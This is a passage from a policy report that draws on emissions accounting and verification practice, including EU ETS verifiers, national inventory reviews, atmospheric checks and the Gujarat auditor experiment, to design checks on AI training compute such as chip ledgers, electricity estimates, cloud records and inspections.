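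Guan and colleagues traced most of the discrepancy to coal. The two sets of statistics differed on how much coal was washed to remove rock and dirt before sale, and on how much manufacturers used. Comparing them showed where the discrepancy arose, but not which set was right.

Later evidence favoured the provinces' higher coal figures. In 2015 China raised its national figures for coal use in earlier years, by as much as 17 per cent for one year, after an economic census found consumption that the annual surveys had missed, particularly at small firms. The same year, Liu and colleagues reported that Chinese coal released about 40 per cent less carbon per tonne than the IPCC's default factors implied. The national statistics had counted too little coal, but outside estimates that used the default factors had assumed too much carbon in each tonne. Errors like these can cancel out, so two totals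 may match even though both calculations are wrong.

### Subtracting the EU ETS

The European Union uses a reconciliation to set obligations. Its member states share responsibility for emissions outside the EU ETS, mainly from road transport, buildings, farming, waste and small industry. Each country has an annual limit for these emissions under the Effort Sharing Regulation. Nobody measures them directly as a group, so the EU calculates what remains:

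effort-sharing emissions = national total − verified ETS emissions of installations − CO2 from domestic flights

The national total leaves out land use and forests. If a country emits 100 Mt, of which ETS installations account for 38 and domestic flights for 0.5, the remaining 61.5 Mt count towards its limit. If that limit is 60, it has to cover the other 1.5 Mt, for example by buying unused allocations from another member state. Any excess it doesn't cover counts against the next year's limit with 8 per cent added, or 1.62 Mt if it covers none.

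The subtraction works only if both totals include the same figure for each plant. Suppose a cement works reports 1.0 Mt to the ETS, but the inventory compiler uses a default factor and estimates its emissions at 0.9 Mt. The calculation then removes 1.0 Mt from a total that includes only 0.9 Mt for the plant, so the country gains room for 0.1 Mt of emissions from cars and farms without cutting anything. If the inventory's figure is 1.1 Mt, the country loses 0.1 Mt. EU rules therefore require governments to check that their inventories are consistent with the ETS reports.

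### Facility data inside the inventory

A compiler can avoid such mismatches by using the facility's own figure in the inventory. The IPCC's 2019 update to its guidelines covers this practice, and EPA (2024) lists 26 inventory categories that use facility reports. For aluminium and adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, EPA took the reported emissions. For glass, it took the activity data and calculated the emissions itself. For lead, it used the reports only to check an estimate made another way. According to a footnote, facility data may be unsuitable for checking an estimate that already depends on them.

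The compiler must make sure the category is complete. Suppose the glassworks that report make 90 per cent of a country's glass and emit 1.8 Mt. Copying that figure into the inventory would leave out the small works that don't report. If those works emit at the same rate per tonne of glass, the full figure is 1.8 ÷ 0.9 = 2.0 Mt.

The compiler also has to keep the series consistent over time, because the US inventory begins in 1990 but facility reports begin in 2010 or 2011. Suppose the old method gives 12 Mt for 1990 and 10 Mt for 2010, while the facility reports give 9 Mt for 2010. Comparing the old 1990 figure with the new 2010 figure would show a cut of 25 per cent, partly because the method changed. If the compiler scales the 1990 figure by 9/10, the ratio of the two 2010 figures, it becomes 10.8 Mt and the cut is 17 per cent. Companies recalculate base-year emissions for the same reason.

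EPA publishes facility data that are trade secrets only as sums that meet agreed criteria for hiding each company's figure. AI companies would probably ask for the same protection, but a sum can hide little when only two or three companies report, since each can subtract its own figure.

### The US facility programme in late 2026

The reporting programme is still law, but it has produced no data for 2025. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 source categories, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Their last reports would cover 2024. Most oil and gas operations would stop reporting until 2034.

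EPA hasn't finalised the proposal, but it has twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, first from 31 March to 30 October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027 (EPA, 2026). National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports that the agency said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and that its online reporting system wasn't ready. Two environmental groups sued over the second delay on 22 October. Some businesses had asked EPA to keep all or part of the programme. Reports for 2026 are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after those for 2025.

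The official inventory stopped before the facility data did. EPA had completed the 2025 edition, which the Environmental Defense Fund obtained through a freedom of information request and published, according to its *Freedom of Information Act documents for the EPA’s greenhouse gas inventory* (2025). The University of Maryland's substitute, *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States* (Desai, Camobreco and colleagues, 2026), covers emissions up to 2024. It puts gross emissions for that year at 6,205 Mt of CO2e, or 5,299 Mt after subtracting what land and forests absorbed.

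An inventory for 2025 would be harder to compile without facility reports. The compiler could still estimate most of the CO2 from combustion using fuel statistics, but for categories such as aluminium and adipic acid would have to extrapolate from 2024 or multiply production by an average emission factor. The inventory would then miss changes in an individual smelter's emissions per tonne of metal, whether the smelter had cut them or its deteriorating equipment had raised them.

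States have filled part of the gap. Colorado made its own reporting forms when the federal system was unavailable. Maine replaced federal figures with Maryland's data, though its latest report was late, as Bangor Daily News (2026) reported. But Maryland's researchers produce the state figures by dividing up the national total, according to the Center for Global Sustainability's *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*. The state figures therefore add up to the national total, so comparing them couldn't expose an error like China's.

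### Three totals for compute

A compute ledger could compare three totals: the chips a country is expected to have, the operations its sites log and the training runs its developers declare. The JRC study by Erben and colleagues discusses several of the records this would need, such as reports of large sales by chip vendors and a map of known clusters, but the three-way comparison is inferred from emissions practice.

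The first total resembles the reference approach. This example counts only H100s in a country that makes none:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| In the country on 1 January | 100,000 |
| Imported during the year | +30,000 |
| Exported | −5,000 |
| Certified as destroyed | −1,000 |
| Should be present on 31 December | 124,000 |
| Listed in site registers | 121,000 |
| Missing | 3,000 |

The gap is 2.4 per cent, which would pass the IPCC's test for fuel. Yet 3,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can perform 3.7 × 10^25 operations in a year, and would reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 operations in ten days. A compute regulator would therefore have to set its tolerance as a number of chips rather than as a percentage of the country's total.

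This accuracy is a long way off. Epoch AI's count left 22 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips without a known owner. Many of these probably belong to companies that don't publish what they buy. But such uncertainty matters because, as in the EU's subtraction, any error in a large total carries over into the small remainder. If the figure of 124,000 chips could be wrong by 2 per cent, the number missing could be anywhere from about 500 to 5,500.

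Chip supply also gives only an upper limit on compute, so the regulator needs the site logs. Suppose the site in country B logs 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year. Declared training runs account for 1.0 × 10^26 of these, including D's 4 × 10^25, and answering users' questions accounts for 1.3 × 10^26. The remaining 2 × 10^25 would be enough to train a model at twice the EU threshold.

The operator may have an innocent explanation, because logs and declarations can use different definitions, as the two US figures for cement do. The European Commission lets developers leave out calculations that they repeat to save memory, but the chips still perform them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about 2 operations to the usual 6 per parameter and token. A log that counted every operation would then show 5.3 × 10^25 for a run that D correctly declared as 4 × 10^25. The ledger would need to list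 repeated calculations separately, so that nobody could mistake them for a secret run or use them to hide one.

Each comparison finds different problems:

| Problem | Chip supply against site registers | Site logs against run declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Secret data centre | Gap | No gap |
| Undeclared run at a registered site | No gap | Gap |
| Developer declares half its operations | No gap | Gap |
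| Developer owns the site and falsifies both records | No gap | No gap |

### Agreement between hardware and architecture estimates

A regulator can also test a single declaration by comparing the developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. According to the JRC study, which cites Sevilla and colleagues (2022), the two typically differ by at most a factor of 2, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

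Erben and colleagues would treat it as evidence of non-compliance if the two estimates differed by more than a factor of 10 or didn't fit other information about the training. A regulator could ask for the inputs behind either estimate.

Gaps between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10 are too large to ignore. If D's hardware estimate were 8 × 10^25 and its architecture estimate 9 × 10^24, the ratio would be 8.9, with the hardware estimate at eight times the EU threshold and the architecture estimate below it. It would make more sense to require an explanation for any gap above a factor of 2 and to keep 10 as the point at which the developer has to prove its case.

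Some causes of a gap are easy to rule out. Hardware faults interrupted the training of Meta's Llama 3 about every three hours, but they lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1 per cent. Shared chips can have a larger effect. If a chip trains one model in 16-bit while running another in 8-bit, the study recommends using the 8-bit peak speed. This doubles the hardware estimate, deliberately erring towards an overcount.

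Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the developer supplies the inputs for both. A developer that reported half its true training time and half its true token count would produce two matching estimates that were both too low.

### Checking the site by its electricity

Electricity use provides a third estimate, and the reading can come from an outside supplier's meter. The JRC study suggests inferring chip-hours from energy use. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

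Suppose each of the 20,000 H100s at the site in country B draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. Over 58.5 days, or 1,404 hours, the site uses

20,000 × 1.4 kW × 1,404 hours = 39.3 million kWh, or about 39 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

An inspector can check D's declaration by working backwards from the site's electricity use. Dividing 39.3 million kilowatt-hours by 1.4 kilowatts per chip gives 28 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips perform 4 × 10^25 operations, which matches the declaration. If D had claimed that the run lasted only 15 days and took 10^25 operations, the site should have used about 10 million kilowatt-hours, a quarter of what it actually used.

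The result depends on the assumptions, though:

| Power per chip | 20% utilisation | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 kW | 2.3 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| 1.4 kW | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| 1.6 kW | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is about four times the lowest, and utilisation causes most of the spread. Electricity use is therefore a good check on how long the chips ran but a poor one on how much training they did. The inspector also has to know the type of chip. If the site had secretly installed chips that perform twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour, the calculation would miss half the compute.

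The study also mentions corporate environmental reports as a source of energy data, provided the figures are detailed enough. An annual company total usually isn't detailed enough. At a company that uses 10,000 GWh a year, D's 39 GWh would be 0.4 per cent of the total, too little to notice. Monthly meter readings for each building would be far more useful.

A regulator could also roughly estimate compute from a finished model's test scores, without seeing any records. The JRC study suggests this for spot checks of models declared to be well below the threshold. If a model used better algorithms than the regulator assumed, the estimate would be too high and the developer could wrongly appear to have hidden compute. At the rate of progress estimated by Ho and colleagues, methods one year newer than assumed would inflate the estimate by a factor of 2.8.

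### Joining cloud providers' records

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has its own records of how much the developer used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can probably use billing and basic technical data to tell large training runs from other work and estimate their compute. Providers wouldn't need to see the customer's code, though they couldn't learn details such as which data the model was trained on. The JRC study adds that the number of chips and the rental time give only an upper limit on the size of a training run.

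Erben and colleagues warn that a developer could split its work between providers. Neither study explains how to add the parts back together, so the following method is an inference. If a developer spread a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally over four clouds, no provider would see a run above 10^26.

| Provider | Customer on the contract | Declared run number | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
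| Cloud 1 | The developer | 17 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Cloud 2 | The developer | 17 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Cloud 3 | A subsidiary | 17 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Cloud 4 | A separate company with the same owner | None | 3 × 10^25 |

A regulator that matched the customers' names would find 6 × 10^25 operations. Matching by corporate group or by run number would bring the total to 9 × 10^25. Only matching by ultimate owner would find all 1.2 × 10^26. Providers would therefore have to check who owns their customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and the JRC study discusses such a duty. But the owner's other company might be doing unrelated work, so a match by owner would justify further questions without proving that there was a single run.

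Network records could help to show whether the four clouds trained the model at the same time or one after another. If they trained it at the same time, their logs should show regular traffic between them. Otherwise, the only trace might be a few large file transfers. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about one terabyte at 16-bit precision, and a transfer of that size is unremarkable for a data centre.

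Resale creates the opposite error, double counting. If Cloud 1 rented its chips from Cloud 5, both could report the same 3 × 10^25 operations. The records should include the site and the chips' serial numbers so the regulator can recognise when two reports cover the same chip-hours.

A regulator can combine only the records it can get. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the JRC study suggests that the EU could start with a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their providers for data as proof of compliance. In the example, the developer would ask Clouds 1 to 3. Their records would add up to 9 × 10^25, below a limit of 10^26, so the regulator would have no reason to contact Cloud 4.

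## Verification: who checks the numbers and how well it works

Comparing totals can't expose a developer that falsifies all of them. Someone has to examine the meters and logs behind the figures, or measure the activity without relying on the developer. Emissions regimes do this in three ways. Operators in the EU ETS hire accredited verifiers, teams of foreign experts review national inventories, and atmospheric scientists estimate emissions from gas concentrations in the air.

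### Accredited verifiers in the EU ETS

A verifier is usually a private company. A national accreditation body tests its competence and accredits it for particular industries, so a firm that knows refineries can't automatically check airlines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets out the work:

1. Before signing a contract, the verifier assesses the risks, the skills it needs and the time the job will take.
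2. It studies the permit, the monitoring plan and earlier results to find where errors are most likely.
3. It writes a plan stating which controls it will test and which data it will sample.
4. It traces figures from the original meter reading or invoice to the final report, repeats calculations and compares the data with outside sources.
5. It visits the site to check instruments, interview staff and look for emission sources missing from the report.
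6. It asks the operator to correct any errors.
7. A reviewer who took no part in the work checks the file, and the verifier issues its opinion.

The opinion gives "reasonable assurance" that the report contains no material misstatement. The regulation defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The materiality level is 5 per cent of reported emissions for installations in categories A and B, and 2 per cent in category C. This comes to 2,786 tonnes for the heating plant that emits 55,720 tonnes, at 5 per cent, and 100,000 tonnes for a plant that emits 5 million tonnes, at 2 per cent.

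Operators must correct every misstatement the verifier points out, however small. The materiality level matters only for misstatements they leave uncorrected, and the verifier can treat even one below that level as material because of its nature or circumstances. Measurement uncertainty within the permitted accuracy tier doesn't count as a misstatement.

The verifier may check some sites remotely if the authority approves. The heating plant could qualify if it burns only natural gas, measures it with a legally controlled meter and uses default factors. The verifier must still visit the first time it checks the plant, after two years without a visit, and after any significant change to the monitoring plan.

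Independence rules forbid a verifier from checking a monitoring system it helped design. A lead auditor who has checked the same installation for five years in a row must take a three-year break from it, though the firm can keep the client. But the operator still pays the firm that judges its report, and a strict verifier risks losing the contract.

### Expert review of national inventories

The UN climate secretariat forms review teams from experts nominated by governments, and nobody reviews their own country. The team sees the country's reporting tables and explanation of methods, and can ask for the underlying data and calculations. Some reviews take place remotely or in a central office. For others, the team spends about a week in the country, mostly with the officials who compile the inventory.

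The experts don't read fuel meters or inspect power stations. If a ministry understates coal use, the experts will probably notice only if the figure conflicts with other data, such as trade statistics. Governments can give the experts confidential data on condition that they don't disclose it, and can merge categories in the published tables to protect commercial or military information.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, reviewers could recommend a substitute estimate and refer serious problems to the Compliance Committee. In April 2008 the committee's enforcement branch suspended Greece from emissions trading, after reviewers found that its system for compiling the inventory no longer met the rules. Greece was allowed to trade again that November. Under the Paris Agreement, reviewers can point out errors and recommend improvements, but only the country can change its figures. The rules require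 reviewers to work in a "non-intrusive, non-punitive manner".

### What the atmosphere shows

HFC-23, the by-product of refrigerant manufacture that some credited projects destroyed, is a good test of official figures. It has almost no natural sources and lasts more than two centuries in the air, so scientists can calculate world emissions from its concentration:

emissions = increase in the amount in the air + amount that broke down

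Suppose the air holds 400,000 tonnes, of which about 1,750 break down in a year. If the amount still rises by 14,150 tonnes, factories must have emitted about 15,900.

China and India began programmes to destroy HFC-23 in 2015. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley et al., 2020) calculated that the programmes should have cut world emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Instead, emissions rose, and in 2018 they reached a record 15,900 tonnes. At the IPCC Fifth Assessment's warming potential of 12,400, that is about 197 million tonnes of CO2e.

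The global figure couldn't show whether known factories had failed to destroy the gas or unknown factories were making it. Park and colleagues, in *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* (2023), used measurements from a station in South Korea to trace about half of the discrepancy to eastern China. They thought known factories were the more likely source. Atmospheric measurements had therefore shown that the reported total was wrong, but it took three more years to find the region, and neither study identified a company.

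Methane is harder to trace because wetlands, cattle and landfills emit it too. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) used aircraft surveys of six American oil and gas regions to estimate that the industry there lost about 3 per cent of the gas it produced, roughly three times the US government's estimate. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2 per cent of well sites caused at least half of the well-site emissions. An inventory that multiplies the number of wells by an average factor can easily miss the emissions from those sites.

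### False data in China

Beijing and Hubei ran pilot trading systems before China's national one opened in 2021. Zhang and colleagues, in *Integrity of firms' emissions reporting in China's early carbon markets* (2019), compared firms' reported emissions with the verified figures. In Beijing, the average discrepancy fell from 17 per cent in 2012 to 4 per cent in 2014 and 2015. In Hubei, it was 6 per cent in 2014 and 5 per cent in 2015.

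The fall in Beijing's discrepancy is weak evidence that firms learned to report properly, because the discrepancy would also shrink if verifiers stopped checking or helped write the reports.

In March 2022 China's environment ministry publicly accused four consultancies and laboratories of falsifying data or failing to check them. The accusations included forged test reports, fake coal samples and verification reports signed by people who hadn't done the work. Some of the accused had worked as verifiers. In the national system, provincial governments hire the verifiers instead of the polluters doing so, but that wasn't enough to prevent these problems.

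Part of the motive came from a rule that was meant to be conservative. A power plant that hadn't tested its coal had to assume a carbon content of 33.56 tonnes per terajoule, well above the usual value. Suppose a plant burned 10,000 terajoules of coal that really contained 27 tonnes per terajoule:

| | Carbon content (t per terajoule) | CO2 if all the carbon burns (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 33.56 | 1,230,000 |
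| Test result | 27 | 990,000 |

The test lowered reported emissions by 240,000 tonnes, worth 12 million yuan at an illustrative price of 50 yuan a tonne. A plant that had forgotten to test its coal could save that money by forging the result, and the maximum fine for false reporting was 30,000 yuan.

The ministry lowered the default to 30.85 in 2022 and made plants upload their coal data and test reports every month, which leaves less time to fabricate them. Regulations in force since May 2024 bar a firm from both preparing and checking reports in the same province. They also set the fine at five to ten times the illegal gain, or at 500,000 to 2 million yuan when there is little or no gain. If the authorities treated the whole 12 million yuan as illegal gain, the minimum fine would now be 60 million yuan. It is hard to say how much falsification these changes have prevented, because undetected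 forgeries are not counted.

A compute ledger that assumed full utilisation when logs were missing would create the same temptation, because a forged log would be valuable. The regulator would have to check late or reconstructed logs most closely.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives concerns ordinary air and water pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the regulator.

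The rules already included safeguards. An audit firm could lose its licence for false reports and could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, a stricter limit than the EU's rotation of lead auditors. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

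The sample contained 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

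Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The reform cut false reports of this kind by about 80 per cent. The figures for airborne particles show how auditors had chosen their numbers. The table gives the share of readings that fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it:

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
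| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so it is unlikely that the reform had simply attracted better auditors.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Accurate audits changed behaviour only where plants expected a serious punishment. The regulator used its harshest penalties in over 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just above it.

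The experiment tested the four changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The results cover two years, and the people who repeated the readings might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. Still, the study gives strong reason not to rely on licences and rotation alone, and the Chinese cases suggest that public payment without surprise checks isn't enough either.

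### Who could check compute

The treaty proposals discuss inspectors and detection at length. The comparison with emissions verifiers below is an inference.

| Emissions check | Possible counterpart for compute | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited verifier | Auditor who examines logs and repeats samples of the work | Chips the developer didn't declare |
| UN expert team | International inspectors inside data centres | Sites the government didn't declare |
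| Atmospheric measurement | Power use, imagery and chip sales | Small sites, and what the chips compute |

Auditors of compute ledgers would need separate accreditation for different skills, such as counting chips and reading training code. Similarly, the European Union's carbon border levy has a separate scope of accreditation for each group of goods, so that national bodies can test verifiers on the relevant processes.

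A materiality level of 5 per cent would be far too loose for a ban. Five per cent of D's model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations is 5.5 × 10^24, more than five times the draft treaty's limit for a whole model. The second part of the European Commission's definition, under which a misstatement is also material if it could affect how the authority treats the report, would transfer better. If a developer declared 9.9 × 10^25 operations under a limit of 10^26, an omission of just over 1 per cent would be material. But if it declared 2 × 10^25, even a 10 per cent error wouldn't change the outcome.

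The Gujarat design would need some changes for AI. Random assignment works best with many auditors and many plants, and only a few companies train the largest models. A fund that all developers contribute to could still pay auditors a fixed fee. The surprise checks are harder to copy, because an auditor can measure a plant's pollution again ten days later, but a training run may have finished by then.

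The closest substitute is to repeat part of the run. Scher and Thiergart describe re-running samples of a declared workload in a data centre that all parties trust. Suppose D had falsified the records for 5 per cent of the 1,404 hours of training in country B. If an auditor repeated 60 hours chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false hour would be

1 − 0.95^60 = 95 per cent

This would take about 4 per cent of the original computing. If only 1 per cent of the hours were false, the auditor would find a false one about 45 per cent of the time with the same sample. The test covers only the work D declared, however many hours the auditor repeats.

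### International inspectors

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which let inspectors follow up a suspicion at short notice. The inspectors would count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. According to Scher and Thiergart, this work could start immediately if governments granted access.

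Such inspectors would have much more power than UN reviewers, who mainly see documents and can't correct a country's inventory under the Paris Agreement. They would need that power because a compute limit is useless if inspectors can only recommend improvements after a forbidden run. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that where monitoring can't give enough confidence, operators should switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. They expect this to work because a data centre's power can be cut from one place, but they haven't tested whether a government would allow it, and their study leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

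### Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can enter only the sites they know about. Emissions mix into the atmosphere, so a station in South Korea can detect a gas from Chinese factories without permission. Computing leaves no such trace. Its nearest equivalents are electricity use and waste heat, which are strongest at the site.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that large sites are fairly easy to recognise from above because of their cooling equipment. The table's last two columns add the time each site would need to reach two limits if it ran H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

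| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What an outsider could see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing distinctive | 10 months | 80 years |

Whether detection works therefore depends on the limit. A single site too small to spot would take most of a year or longer to reach 10^26, and inspectors might hear of it from other sources in that time. But a site of 1,000 chips could pass the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 in a month. Several small sites working together would reach either limit faster.

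The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from one classifier that found all the larger data centres in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government actively hides its data centres, nobody can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records have a different weakness, because many customers without AI chips have similar records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw power day and night, and the United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. Inspectors can use a steady load to decide where to look, but it doesn't show that a building contains AI chips. They would also need utilities to cooperate, whereas satellite monitoring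 requires no permission.

Chip sales give a rough ceiling on what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work would trace many of the chips with no known owner but leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which is still 50 times the number at the site in country B. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the number of untraced chips from growing but wouldn't find those already sold.

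Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews may reveal what instruments miss. Scher and Thiergart expect both to work for many kinds of rule and think both have good precedents. But a small site has fewer employees who could report it, so these methods, like the others, work less well there.

### What works now and what needs new hardware

Governments could already count chips, install cameras, inspect factories, compare sales records and buy satellite images. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most other methods needed years of research, and in 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still describe the solutions as unfinished.

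Re-running workloads needs no new chips, but it needs a data centre that rival governments trust not to leak or alter the work. Nobody has built one for this purpose. Other methods need added hardware. Inspectors could verify a chip's approximate location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world, provided nobody could extract the secret key that identifies it. A tamper-resistant processor beside the chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared work without revealing the memory to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

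Until then, they argue, physical access can often replace the missing technology. This is reasonable for a few hundred large sites but would be expensive for tens of thousands of small ones. It also requires governments to accept foreign inspectors in places they may prefer to keep closed.

### Commercial and military secrets

An ETS verifier must keep a client's information confidential, but most of what it sees, such as a cement works' fuel invoices, is of limited use to anyone else. A leak would do more harm to an AI developer, because anyone who copies its code, data and model gets much of what the developer spent its money on. If the inspector works for a rival government, a leak could also harm national security.

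Inspectors can limit this risk by collecting less. They don't need access to the code to count chips or to limit the data that passes between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart say that temporary access to the code would make it easier to classify what chips are doing, so a developer that refuses access leaves the inspector with weaker evidence.

Military computing is harder to verify than military fuel use. In national inventories, a government can hide the fuel its armed forces use by adding it to a broader category, and the national total remains correct. This approach would fail for a limit on individual training runs, because a combined figure for military computing could include a forbidden run.

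The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a possible compromise. Under its rules on managed access, a country facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, but must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it has complied. In a compute inspection, logging off the computers would remove the main evidence. A military site could instead let inspectors check its chip count and outside connections, or keep its chips below the number needed for a forbidden run. Both ideas are inferences, and a government that wanted a large military model would not accept either.

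### Permitted and limited uses of the same chip

Emissions verifiers rarely ask why fuel was burned, because a tonne of CO2 counts the same whatever the purpose. A compute inspector has to find out what chips were used for, because the same chip can train models or run finished ones, and a limit on training normally restricts only the training.

The nearest case in the EU ETS is sustainable aviation fuel. Once an airport mixes it with ordinary fuel, nobody can tell which aircraft burned it, so the verifier checks that the airline hasn't claimed more than it bought and kept, that the claim stays within the maximum blend, and that nobody has claimed the same fuel elsewhere. A compute auditor could compare totals in a similar way. If a company says it used its chips all year to answer users' questions, the volume of answers should account for the chip-hours.

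This works less well when a model's answers are used in training. For example, the work of INTELLECT-2's volunteers would have looked like ordinary use of a model. An inspector would have to follow the output to its destination. Limiting the traffic between chips wouldn't solve this, because a group of chips needs little bandwidth to send out text.

Automatic classification would also produce many false alarms. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to identify workloads from power use when a government is trying to deceive inspectors. If violations were rare, even a good test would flag mostly innocent sites. Suppose two of 1,000 data centres are training forbidden models, and a test catches 95 per cent of violators but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would raise about 52 alarms, of which about two would be real. Inspectors would have to look more closely at all 52 sites, and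 50 innocent operators would have to reveal their most valuable secrets to clear themselves.

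## Leakage: when a limit moves the activity elsewhere

A verifier can confirm that a cement works has cut its emissions without knowing whether a foreign works now makes the missing cement. Leakage is growth of the limited activity outside the limit, caused by the limit. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, give the usual measure:

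leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the limit ÷ cut in emissions inside it

Suppose a carbon price leads a country's cement works to cut their emissions by 10 Mt, partly by making less cement. Builders import more cement instead, and foreign works emit an extra 2 Mt. The leakage rate is 20 per cent, and world emissions fall by 8 Mt. A rate above 100 per cent would mean the policy had raised world emissions, which could happen if the foreign works emitted much more per tonne of cement.

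Both figures are differences from what would have happened without the policy, so two countries' inventories are not enough to calculate a leakage rate. If foreign emissions rose by 5 Mt but a building boom would have caused 3 Mt of that anyway, only 2 Mt is leakage.

### How emissions leak

Production can relocate. In the short run, foreign rivals with lower costs win customers. Over a longer period, companies build their next plant abroad.

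A company with plants in several countries can also shift work between them. This should be the quickest form of relocation because the company already owns the other plant.

Leakage can happen through fuel prices without any factory moving. If Europe burns less coal, the world price falls and buyers elsewhere burn more. If Europe cuts its use by 100 Mt and the lower price leads others to burn an extra 20 Mt, a fifth of the saving is lost.

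Leakage can also be negative. A company that develops a cleaner process to meet a limit in one country may use it in all its plants.

### Why forecasts and measurements differ

Economists have forecast leakage with models of world trade and measured it with company data, and the forecasts are usually higher. Branger and Quirion combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies and found a typical range of 5 to 25 per cent, with a mean of 14 per cent. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found a mean of 27 per cent in a different set of 25 studies. About a third of those studies used models that don't cover the whole economy, which tended to give higher rates. One study they cite estimated a rate of 45 per cent for California, where utilities can import electricity from neighbouring states.

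Studies of the EU ETS have found much less leakage. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tracked the emissions of 1,122 multinationals by region from 2007 to 2014. The EU ETS regulated 261 of them. If the regulated companies had moved emissions out of Europe, Europe's share of their total should have fallen faster than at the other companies. The study found no such shift and ruled out a leakage rate above 14 per cent.

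Colmer, Martin and colleagues found in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* that regulated manufacturers cut their emissions by 14 to 16 per cent and invested in equipment that used less energy. They found no sign that the manufacturers had outsourced work to unregulated firms or markets. The data covered French firms from 1996 to 2012, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, also titled *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*

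These results contradict the forecasts less sharply than they seem to. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could rule out a leakage rate of 14 per cent, the mean forecast in Branger and Quirion's review, but a true rate of 10 per cent would fit both their results and the forecasts. The company data also start in 2007, two years after the EU ETS began. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues argue that little could have leaked earlier because allowances were plentiful and cheap, but the French firms had already cut emissions by 14 per cent in that first phase.

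The two methods also measure different things. A model can add up leakage through trade and fuel prices across the world economy. A comparison between regulated and unregulated companies can't detect the effect of cheaper coal, because both groups pay the same world price. On the other hand, many models assume that capital can't move between countries, and investment is where researchers have found the clearest leakage. Chen and colleagues sorted the measured results by type:

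| Where researchers looked | Result |
|---|---|
| International trade in goods | No significant effect overall |
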